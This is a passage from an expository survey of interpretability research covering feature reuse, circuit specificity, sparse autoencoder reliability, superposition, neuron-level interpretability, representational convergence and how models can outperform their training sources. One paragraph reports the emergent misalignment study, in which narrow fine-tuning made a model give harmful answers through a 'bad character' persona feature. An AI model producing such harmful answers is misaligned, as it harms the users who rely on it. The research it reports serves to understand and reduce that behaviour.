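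On problems that the model had answered correctly, removing the nine labelling features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine random features with similar activity cut it to 93.6% on average. Removing a task's own features lowered accuracy more than removing random ones for all four tasks and all three kinds of autoencoder, though for copying the difference was sometimes small (95.7% against 98.3%). Hoang and colleagues showed that each set of features matters to its own task and that some sets overlap. But they removed all of a task's features at once, so they did not show that the shared features have the same function in each task.

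Their other main finding was that removing the same feature from many prompts seldom changed the outputs in a consistent direction, especially for the features used in these in-context tasks. This makes sense for an operation like copying, because the word to copy is different each time. A feature can therefore be reusable even if adding it doesn't push the model towards any particular answer.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a feature that affects a model's behaviour across subjects. Researchers trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in one narrow area, such as car maintenance, and the model began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model before and after this training, and found several "persona" features that had become more active. The most influential one normally responds to quotations from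 morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original model produced harmful answers, and subtracting it from the retrained model reduced them.

Adding and removing the feature changed behaviour on many topics, so it meets the test for reuse. It also suggests how reuse could happen without anyone intending it. A feature for "a bad character is speaking" helps a model predict novels and internet arguments, and training on bad car advice could strengthen that feature instead of teaching the model about cars. But this kind of feature concerns how a model behaves, so it isn't evidence that skills transfer as easily.

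### Circuits that are consistent but not specific

The most systematic evidence against simple reuse comes from *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026), which tested whether a model solves different examples of one task with the same parts, and whether those parts are specific to that task. The study covered five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and six tasks: addition, logic, working out which person a sentence refers to, finding a colour mentioned in the prompt, and easy and hard science questions.

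For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated how much every component contributed to the answer and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of the examples. They measured consistency as the share of an example's circuit that belonged to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they ablated circuits and compared the drops in accuracy:

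specificity gap = drop from ablating the task's own circuit − average drop from ablating the other tasks' circuits

If a model loses 60 points on addition without the addition circuit and 58 points without the circuits for other tasks, the gap is 2 points, so the addition circuit is hardly specific to addition. The researchers measured this gap for whole attention heads and feedforward blocks, and again for individual neurons, using two methods of estimating contributions, EAP-IG and RelP.

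| Parts studied | Method | Median consistency | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and feedforward blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and feedforward blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Large components recur from one example to the next, but ablating them hurts performance on nearly every task. Neurons are much more task-specific, but few recur even across examples of the same task. Neither seems to be a general feature that a model applies wherever it is useful.

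Overlap between tasks in large components, such as attention heads and feedforward blocks, is weaker evidence of reuse than is often argued. In a study of GPT-2 Medium cited by Li and Subramani, researchers found that two related tasks shared 78% of their attention heads and took this as a sign of a shared algorithm. But addition and science questions also share most of their large components, and it is hard to see what algorithm they would have in common. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six tasks shared 17 components. Fourteen were feedforward blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mainly attended to the start of the text. A feedforward block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can use the same block without using anything in it for the same purpose.

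The circuits found also depend heavily on the method. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. Treating either method's circuits as the way the model really divides its work would be risky.

The low consistency of neurons is a more direct challenge, but it may partly reflect how narrow neurons are. A neuron that responds only to results between 150 and 180 can't contribute to half of all sums, however often the model reuses it. If the model stores features in superposition, the useful unit might also be a direction spread over many neurons. Li and Subramani tested this on Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoder features, which were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent, so changing the unit didn't resolve the low consistency. Li and Subramani add that overlap between tasks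 might be useful, because a model with general operations for finding and linking information could apply them to new problems.

### How common reused groups are

Li and Subramani chose their tasks in advance, but a model's computation may not be organized around the tasks people define. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) instead derived groups of neurons from the data. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts, identified the most influential neurons for each, and grouped neurons that appeared together unusually often. They then tested the groups on new prompts. A group passed if removing it changed the prediction, and if keeping it while removing almost all the other neurons in the same layers left the prediction mostly intact.

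One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes words that begin with a vowel more likely after "an". Removing the group changed most predictions after "an", with a median Kullback–Leibler divergence of 4.99. Keeping only those six of the 86,016 neurons in the six layers, plus four that rank among the most influential on more than 20% of prompts, gave a divergence of just 0.053. A multiplication group worked on problems like "2*8=", prime factors and conversions from kilometres to miles. Shilov and colleagues also cite a study that found 28 neurons in the same model used for addition in both arithmetic and questions about months, weekdays and hours.

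There are thousands of such groups of neurons, so reuse isn't limited to a few examples. But they explained the contribution of at least one layer on only 10.3% of new prompts, and of at least twelve layers on 3.3%. Many have narrow functions, such as completing the phrase "each other" or closing a bracket. The rest of the model's work may depend on larger groups, or the search may have missed some small groups.

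### Separate mechanisms for the same knowledge

A model that gives consistent answers may still use different mechanisms to produce them. Researchers at Anthropic found that Claude used different mechanisms to process the claims that bananas are yellow and that bananas are red, a case *MIT Technology Review* described in 2026. Claude did not recall what colour bananas are and compare it with each claim, as one would expect. One part of the model represented that bananas are yellow, and another that the sentence "Bananas are yellow" is true.

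This matters because the two parts could disagree. If someone changed the first part, Claude might call bananas green but still accept the sentence saying they were yellow. This possibility also limits what we can conclude from the experiments on France and China, because even if a swap works for questions about capitals, the model may judge a statement about capitals by a different representation. The banana case is only one example, though, so it doesn't show how often models store knowledge twice.

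Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that this kind of duplication could be common. Under their "fractured entangled representation" hypothesis, ordinary training can produce a network that gives the right outputs but is internally disorganised. A representation is fractured if the network handles one idea in several disconnected pieces, and entangled if ideas that should be independent interfere with one another.

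The researchers tested this on very small networks that each draw a single picture by taking a pixel's position and outputting its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they found interesting, with no final image in mind. The researchers then trained other networks to draw the same pictures using gradient descent, the method used for language models. The two kinds of network produced almost identical pictures but worked differently inside. In the bred network for a skull, changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye. Changing weights in the trained network mostly distorted the picture in ways unrelated to its parts.

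The experiment proves that a network can produce a perfect output without reusable features, but it is much weaker evidence about language models. A network that draws one skull gains nothing by treating the jaw as a separate part, because it never has to draw the mouth open. A language model trains on millions of sentences that mention France, and because it has a limited number of weights, it can lower its loss by using one representation of France for many of those sentences. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models are fractured too, but they didn't test this. If they are right, we would expect results like the banana case and the failed verb swaps in Gemma. The antonym swaps in Claude are hard to explain if fracture is complete, because features taken from an English prompt worked in a Chinese one.

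## Whether features are real parts of a model and recur in other models

Most of the evidence for reuse comes from tools that researchers have to configure. The transcoder that Lindsey and colleagues used on Claude had 30 million features because they built it with that many. If a feature is partly a product of the tool that finds it, we can learn little about how much the model stores by counting features.

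A feature can be real in a weak or a strong sense. In the weak sense, changing it inside the model changes the output predictably, as in the swaps that turned "the opposite of small" into "the opposite of hot". Counting features requires the strong sense, in which a feature is one of the units the model itself computes with. A different tool applied to the same model should then find the same feature.

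### How far a dictionary depends on its training

The features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns depend partly on its seed, the number that determines its random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their seeds and matched each entry in one dictionary with its closest counterpart in another. For dictionaries of about 131,000 entries, trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared. If SAEs discovered a model's own units, the seed would hardly matter. SAEs that penalise the summed strengths of their active entries were more consistent across seeds than a newer kind that keeps a fixed number of the strongest entries. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a useful way to divide up activations, but not a full list of the features a model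 uses.

The other 70% could still be real features. If a model has millions of features and each dictionary has room for 131,000, two dictionaries could contain different ones. A larger dictionary should then keep the features a smaller one found and add more. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested this by moving entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones (*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, 2025). Some entries improved the reconstruction because they held information the smaller dictionary lacked. Others held the same information as existing entries but divided it differently. The researchers also trained a second SAE on the directions in a dictionary, and it split an entry for "Einstein" into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The dictionaries were therefore incomplete, and their entries were not the smallest possible units.

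The way SAEs are trained helps explain this. Suppose a model represents French text as (1, 0) and legal text as (0, 1), so a French contract is (1, 1). A dictionary with one entry for each rebuilds that vector using strengths of 1 and 1, for a total of 2. If the dictionary also has a length-one entry for French legal text, (0.71, 0.71), it can rebuild the vector from that entry alone, at a strength of about 1.41. Both reconstructions are accurate, but the training penalty grows with the sum of the strengths, so it is lower for the combined entry. A large enough dictionary will therefore tend to contain a feature for French legal text, even though the model represents French and law separately.

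In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. They had a language model describe the resulting features, then scored the descriptions by how well they predicted when each feature was active. The scores were similar to those for trained transformers, because a random network still turns different tokens into different vectors, and text itself has a structure that an SAE can pick up. A readable description of a feature is therefore not evidence that the model learned anything. Causal tests such as ablation are safer, since a random network has no abilities to damage.

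SAEs also leave out part of what the model uses. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, Bushnaq (2024) estimated how much worse a model predicts when the residual stream at one layer is replaced with the reconstruction from one of the best SAEs of the time. The model usually became about as good at prediction as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He thought papers obscured this by reporting losses on an ordinary scale. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because each further reduction takes more computing power than the last. Neel Nanda agreed with the general point but replied that the conversion to computing power is hard to get right. The estimate is more than two years old and applied to a single layer. Tracing a circuit through several layers would add the errors of several SAEs.

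A feature that seems to have an obvious meaning may also have others. In a 2026 case, a feature for coffee was also active on coffins. Someone who looked only at its strongest examples could easily miss this, and steering with it might then add something other than coffee. On AxBench, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), SAE features were worse at steering Gemma 2 models than simpler methods, and plain prompting worked best. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) partly remedied this in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*. The features that respond to a concept are often not the ones that make a model write about it, and choosing features by their effect on the output made SAEs two to three times better at steering.

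These results cast more doubt on feature counts than on the experiments on reuse. When features taken from an English prompt change Claude's answer in Chinese, the direction affects Claude's output whether or not a second SAE would have divided it the same way. The swap can't show whether the direction is one unit, part of one, or several.

### Whether a model consists entirely of features

Lewis Smith, a researcher at Google DeepMind, questioned the aim of listing all of a model's features in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). He accepts that models represent many properties as directions. The strong hypothesis is that they represent everything this way, so a full list of features and the circuits connecting them would explain all of a model's behaviour. Smith thinks researchers often move from the well-supported claim to the much stronger one.

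His main argument distinguishes explicit from tacit representation. He borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which someone says that a chess program thinks it should get its queen out early. This may be a true and useful description of how the program plays, but no part of the program has to represent "get the queen out early", because the tendency results from many rules about other things. Someone who listed all the program's explicit features would therefore miss the tendency.

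Subtraction in language models may be a similar case. The narrow rules that Nikankin and colleagues found produce the answer together, but none of them represents the method of subtraction. Claude represents the count of characters in a line along a curve through six dimensions, which raises a different difficulty. An SAE would have to split the curve into separate dictionary entries, and their number would depend on the size of the dictionary.

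A defender of the strong hypothesis can reply that tacit knowledge still depends on explicit parts, and that a full account of those parts would include how they combine. That may be so, but then a list of labels would not be enough to show what a model knows. The claim that models reuse features doesn't depend on the strong hypothesis. It requires only that a model uses some directions in many contexts, even if much of what the model does involves no feature that anyone could name.

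### The dispute over superposition

Researchers turned to dictionaries of features because single neurons seemed impossible to interpret. A neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated things is called polysemantic. The leading explanation for such neurons became superposition, in which features share neurons because there are more features than neurons.

Superposition implies polysemantic neurons, but they can also occur without it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that polysemantic units appear even in models with spare capacity. Redundancy due to training noise could also cause them, as could rotation, in which the model's features lie at an angle to its neurons. A model with two features and two neurons could give each feature its own neuron, but if the features have the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), both neurons respond to both features.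 Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that dictionary methods can recover readable features even without superposition, so the success of SAEs doesn't confirm superposition either.

Most direct tests have used toy networks whose features the experimenters chose. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a more realistic test, in which an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons was trained to copy a layer of 8,192 neurons from a language model designed so that few neurons are active at once. The copy had a normalised error of 0.078, where zero would be exact. A layer can therefore do nearly the same work with an eighth of the neurons, as superposition requires. The result doesn't establish whether commercial models compress their features in this way, because no one trains them to imitate a wider network.

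In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an American interpretability start-up, withdrew the case for superposition that he had helped make. A 2020 paper he co-wrote had made famous a neuron in Google's image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata says that he and his colleagues misread the neuron, and that it detects a V shape. It also responds to foxes' faces, V-shaped flames and the corner of a pool table, while round shapes suppress it. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

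His broader evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. In the original, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were readable. After he adopted later improvements in network design, keeping the size and training data the same, 99% to 100% of them were. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts, rather than packing unrelated things together as superposition suggests they would. For example, a small network had a single neuron for cars, while larger ones had many neurons for particular kinds of car.

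The essay also revisits a circuit in which InceptionV1 seemed to spread a car feature over several dog neurons to store it for later use. Cammarata found that no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit like it.

He explains most remaining mixtures by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron extends its role step by step during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This differs from superposition because each step has a reason. But a chain of small steps can connect almost anything, and people are good at finding a theme after the fact. The V-shape account is more convincing because it also fits images not used to argue for it and correctly rules out round shapes. Each of the other neurons would need a similar check.

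### The return to single neurons

Neurons have one advantage over SAE features, which is that nobody disputes that they are parts of the model. Each one adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation:

contribution = *a* × *w*

Here *a* depends on the input and *w* is fixed after training. If *w* is (0.6, 0, 0.8), an activation of 2 adds (1.2, 0, 1.6) and an activation of −1 adds (−0.6, 0, −0.8). The two signs can have different effects, so Cammarata counts them separately and calls them poles.

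From what he calls preliminary audits of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. He warns that these numbers depend on how weak an activation has to be before it is ignored. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The numbers also depend on what someone regards as one thing, such as whether similar idioms in two languages count as one or two. He says he kept the estimate mainly because early readers felt lost without a rough number.

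His results for GPT-2 XL, an older model, are useful because an earlier audit covered the same model. In 2023, when he worked at OpenAI, his project could interpret only 1.7% of its neurons. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. The margin of error is about four percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference. But only the tools and the standard changed between the audits, not the model. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed reactions to the essay on his blog, thezvi, also warns that the rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't compare like with like. He considers the essay a solid contribution that is overstated in places.

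*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion that Goodfire published on 10 November, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to only a few groups of neurons, called experts. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations at each token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence on later layers came from its most extreme activations, roughly the top and bottom 3%.

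Tigges and colleagues studied what each neuron does by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped the cases into what they call modes. For example, a neuron that usually responds to Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest, though they accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

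They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Using the description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That is a fairly easy test, because most random passages have nothing to do with a specific topic such as Colorado. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and substituted the activations that a model predicted from the description alone. In the neuron's high-activation range, this repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be hard to do if the descriptions were wrong about what activates them.

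Goodfire, valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026 according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, stands to gain if customers and investors believe that models are easy to understand. Some of the support for these conclusions comes from elsewhere, including *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which found before the essay appeared that circuits need about as few neurons as SAE features. If so, using a dictionary doesn't reduce the number of parts in a circuit.

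The first outside test of Goodfire's sparsity result was mixed. In an unreviewed post, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) applied a similar method to 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss, and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons in total. The number also rose with size in the Qwen3, OLMo and Granite families, though by less. So even if each neuron is readable, explaining a single prediction by a large model may require reading hundreds of thousands of them.

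The same post reports that the Goodfire figure leaves out an expert that is active on every token. Including that expert raises the share of active neurons kept under Goodfire's rule from 7.8% to about 18%, though only 12% are needed if all the neurons are ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sorts the tokens before the neurons receive them. inneratom-ai hasn't yet checked this in Goodfire's model or tested the 90% estimate.

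*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), by two researchers at Anthropic, examines what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B helps the model name both John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs have little in common, but the neuron promotes the token "John" in both cases. An automated description of what activates the neuron didn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap estimate that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

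They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that these kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Facts were more spread out, since making a model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they report that neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

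The 1% figure covers only unrelated concepts that a neuron adds at the same moment, so a neuron could still have unrelated uses at different times. Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic also depends on the definition. The John neuron does if judged by its inputs, but not if judged by its output, which has one job. Cammarata's *Titanic* neuron also seemed less polysemantic once its output was considered. In some of its apparently unrelated cases, the next word was "boat", which his tool had missed because it analyzed only earlier text.

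Neel Nanda objects that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of Cammarata's examples still look polysemantic. IBTimes UK quotes Nanda calling the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He also worries that studying neurons one at a time would miss what they do together. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a harmful plan only when a neuron for socks is also active. Smith's point about tacit knowledge likewise implies that a model may be hard to understand even if each of its parts is clear.

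Neurons with one clear meaning could be evidence for or against reusable features, because that meaning may be general or narrow. Cammarata reports that larger models learn narrower neurons, and he found one that tracks the satisfaction of a cheap purchase working better than an expensive one. Mowshowitz compares such neurons to German compound words, since the model seems to add a neuron for each new concept. A model made of millions of narrow detectors would be readable, but it would also look rather like the bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues described.

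### Whether different models learn the same features

If features are more than products of the tool used to find them or accidents of one training run, other models should have them too. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, published in 2024, compared five GPT-2 models that had the same design and training data but different random starting weights. It counted a neuron as universal if some neuron in the other models was reliably active on the same inputs. Only 1% to 5% of neurons qualified.

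That test is strict because it requires a single neuron in one model to match a single neuron in the other. If one model has a single neuron for cars and another has separate ones for vans and taxis, none of them will match well even though both models represent cars. SAEs could in principle avoid this problem by finding directions rather than single neurons. But two SAEs trained on the same model may share only 30% of their features, so a low overlap between SAEs trained on two different models wouldn't prove that the models differ.

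Researchers can avoid this problem by using a single dictionary for several models, as SharedSAE did in September 2026. They can then compare how strongly an entry is active in each model without matching two lists. A shared dictionary can also exaggerate agreement, because its capacity is limited and training favors entries that help reconstruct several models' activations over those that help with only one. If removing an entry had the same effect in each model, that would be good evidence that the models share the feature.

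In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) compare models without dictionaries, using whole patterns of similarity among the models' representations. They propose that as models become more capable, their representations converge, even between text and image models, because all of them are learning about the same world. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. The hypothesis treats a photograph and its caption as two such shadows of the same event.

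The test uses pictures with captions. For each picture, the researchers find the ten other pictures that a vision model places nearest to it and the ten other captions that a language model places nearest to its caption. If three of those captions belong to the ten nearest pictures, the score for that picture is 0.3. The average score over all pictures measures how well the two models agree. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models.

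The highest score was only about 0.16, which means fewer than two neighbours in ten were shared. With 1,000 pictures, two random lists of ten would share about 0.1 neighbours on average, for a score of 0.01. The agreement is far above chance but far from complete. Huh and colleagues say they don't know whether 0.16 reflects weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

They also offer a mathematical reason to expect convergence. Under idealised conditions, a model that learns which things occur together will represent the similarity of two events *a* and *b* by their pointwise mutual information, up to a constant:

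similarity(*a*, *b*) = log [ *P*(*a*, *b*) / ( *P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*) ) ]

Suppose it rains on 10% of days, people carry umbrellas on 10%, and both happen on 8%. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide on 1% of days, so their similarity is log(0.08/0.01), or about 2.08. Unrelated events have a similarity of zero. A model trained on photographs and one trained on diaries would learn the same similarity if both sources recorded every event faithfully. Huh and colleagues recognise that real sources don't, since pictures and captions each convey some information that the other doesn't.

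Later tests have supported a narrower version. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied models that turn a whole text into one vector. They trained a system to translate one model's vectors into another's without any examples of the same text in both. The translated vectors had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the second model's own vectors, where 1 means the same direction. This could work only if the two models arrange texts in much the same way.

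*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) tested whether some of the measured agreement between models comes from the measurements themselves. It found that similarity scores rise with the width and depth of the networks even when nothing meaningful has changed. To correct for this, the researchers used scores from shuffled data, in which items no longer corresponded, as a baseline. Most of the apparent convergence in measures of overall structure then disappeared. The models still matched on which items were close neighbours, but not on how far apart those items were. Two models may therefore both place a caption about a beagle near one about a spaniel without having the same overall structure.

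Agreement between language models could also come from their training text. Developers train them on overlapping collections of web pages, books and code, and other models wrote some of the newer text. People write about sharks mostly when sharks attack someone, so the words "shark" and "attack" occur together far more often than actual shark behavior would suggest. Two models trained on such text would both place the ideas close together. Their agreement would be real, but it would reflect how people write about sharks rather than how sharks behave.

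The comparison between text and images is better evidence that the world is the source, because some of the vision models were trained without captions. People could still be the source, since they choose what to photograph as well as what to write about, and they favour some of the same subjects in both. A more decisive experiment would train models on separate collections of text that describe the same facts but contain different mistakes and preoccupations. If the models still matched where those mistakes differed, the world would be the better explanation.

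## How a model can outperform every author it learned from

A language model that perfectly reproduced the patterns in its training text would make the same mistakes as that text, just as often. It could still score higher than everyone who wrote the text if their mistakes differ, or if they mostly write about what they know. Small experiments show both effects clearly, but it is less clear how much either explains about large models trained on the web, where many people make the same mistakes.

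### Why copying alone isn't enough

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, use that word for a model scoring higher than the best of the people or programs that produced its training data. They call these sources experts, even when they aren't very good. For an input *x*, such as a chess position, expert *f*ᵢ gives a probability to each possible output *y*, such as a move. A reward function scores each output, and *R*(*f*) is the average reward that *f* earns on a set of test inputs. With *k* experts and a trained model *f̂*, transcendence means that

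*R*(*f̂*) > max *R*(*f*ᵢ), over *i* = 1, …, *k*

To find out when this can happen, they imagine a model with unlimited training data that can learn any function. On every input, each expert is equally likely to supply the training answer. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those in the data, so the model learns the average of the experts:

*f̂*(*y* | *x*) = (1/*k*) Σ *f*ᵢ(*y* | *x*)

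If the model's answers are random draws from these probabilities, its expected reward is the average of the experts' rewards:

*R*(*f̂*) = (1/*k*) Σ *R*(*f*ᵢ) ≤ max *R*(*f*ᵢ)

For example, a model trained on experts who are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time is right 70% of the time. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so this model never outperforms its best expert.

The proof assumes that the temperature is 1 and that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. Transcendence becomes possible if either assumption fails.

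### Low temperature as a majority vote

As the temperature approaches zero, a model always gives its most probable answer. If its probabilities are an average over many experts, this is the answer with the most support among them, so a low temperature acts as a vote. Zhang and colleagues prove that the model outperforms every expert at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if its most probable answer earns a higher average reward than the best expert does.

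An answer can win the vote even if no expert favours it. Suppose two chess players each find the right move 40% of the time and otherwise blunder, each with a different wrong move. Averaging their probabilities gives the right move 40% and each blunder 30%, so the most likely move is the right one, even though both players usually get it wrong.

With more authors and more ways to be wrong, the effect can be very large. Suppose that on every question, 20% of authors are right and the other 80% spread their mistakes evenly over 50 wrong answers, so each wrong answer gets 1.6%. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 0.5 is the same as squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one. The right answer then has a probability of

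0.2² / (0.2² + 50 × 0.016²) = 0.04 / 0.0528 ≈ 0.76

(Zhang and colleagues' proof applies the softmax to probabilities instead of logits, which gives different numbers at 0.5 but the same result as the temperature approaches zero.)

Now suppose 30% of the authors make the same mistake, 20% are still right, and the remaining 50% are spread over the other 49 wrong answers. The table shows how often the model is right in each case.

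| Temperature | Mistakes spread evenly | 30% of authors share a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 30% |
| 0.25 | over 99% | 16% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

In the second case, lowering the temperature to 0.5 helps a little because it removes most of the scattered mistakes. But it also raises the shared mistake from 30% to 67%, and at much lower temperatures the right answer becomes less likely too. The best author is right 20% of the time in both cases, so the difference in results comes from how the mistakes are distributed.

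A simple tally of answers would produce the same numbers, so transcendence of this kind is evidence of pooling but not of reusable features.

### Chess players rated up to 1000

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory by training transformers with 50 million weights on games from Lichess, a free chess website. They trained each model only on games by players rated up to a limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The model learned to predict the text of a game move by move, without being given the board, the rules or the players' ratings. To rate the models, the researchers had each one play 100 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at each of three levels. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

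At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500, although another passage in the paper gives the first model's rating as nearer 1450. These two models surpassed the players they learned from only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them at any temperature.

The researchers also used Stockfish to estimate how much each move changed the chance of winning. In 100 games by the model trained on the weakest players, choosing moves at the lowest temperature raised the chance of winning by an average of only 2.15 percentage points compared with ordinary sampling, but by over five points in some positions. Weak players may play reasonably until a critical moment and then blunder in different ways. If so, a vote among them would help most at those moments.

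The researchers think the third model failed because stronger players' moves are less diverse. A player rated 1000 may be like a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but a player rated 1500 isn't like a noisy player rated 2000. To measure diversity, they took positions that occurred often in the data and calculated the entropy of the players' moves, divided by its largest possible value:

diversity = −Σ *p*(move) log₂ *p*(move) / log₂(number of legal moves)

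Diversity is 1 if players choose equally among all legal moves and 0 if they all make the same one. With 20 legal moves, an even split between two of them gives 1 / 4.32, or 0.23. Average diversity fell as the rating limit rose, as the explanation requires. But this compares only three datasets and covers mainly openings and endgames, because most positions in between occur only once. A model of this size may also be unable to play much above a rating of 1500 when it isn't shown the board, whoever it learns from. That would explain why models trained on such different players ended up with similar ratings.

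After about move 15, hardly any position has come up before, so the model can't simply count earlier moves as votes. It has to pool moves from similar positions, much as Shalizi describes for text. Zhang and colleagues plotted the activations of the model's last layer and found that positions with similar chances of winning tended to lie close together. The plot doesn't prove that the model uses this information, but doing well in new positions requires some kind of general representation. The chess result is therefore better evidence of reusable features than the voting theory alone would suggest.

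They found that language models with 163 million to 7 billion weights also answered reading-comprehension questions better at low temperatures. This fits the theory, but they didn't compare those models with the best authors the models had learned from, and a low temperature also removes a model's own random errors. They stress that all these results come from removing errors, and that none is evidence of a model finding a solution no human expert could have devised.

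### When authors write about what they know

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this effect skill denoising in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They distinguish it from skill selection, in which a model learns each subject mainly from the people who know it, and skill generalization, in which a model combines facts that were spread across different experts. They kept the structure of a real database of facts but replaced its people and places with fictional ones, so that GPT-2 couldn't already know the answers. They then trained GPT-2 on paragraphs written by simulated experts, with sentences such as "The capital of X is Y".

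In the denoising experiment, each expert knew a random share of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy was close to the experts', as the proof implies.

Abreu and colleagues point out that real people who don't know a subject often share misconceptions. Selection, where experts write more of the text in their own field, can correct these even though a vote can't. Suppose a lawyer is right on 90% of legal questions and 10% of medical ones, and a doctor is the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 50%. If each writes half the text on both subjects, a model that copies them also scores 50%. But if each writes 90% of the text in their own field, the model scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, on both subjects,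 so it outperforms both experts on the test at a temperature of 1. Zhang and colleagues' proof doesn't apply here, because the experts aren't equally likely to answer every question.

For two experts *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues derive a condition that must hold for a model to beat both in this way. Let *r*ₐ(*x*) be the expected reward of expert *a* on input *x*, and let *g*(*a* | *x*) be the probability that text about *x* comes from *a*. Then, on average over the test inputs,

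E[ (*r*ₐ(*x*) − *r*ᵦ(*x*)) × (*g*(*a* | *x*) − *g*(*b* | *x*)) ] > 0

where the subscript β stands for expert *b*. In words, the expert who is better on a subject must tend to write more about it. For the lawyer and doctor, the value on both subjects is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64.

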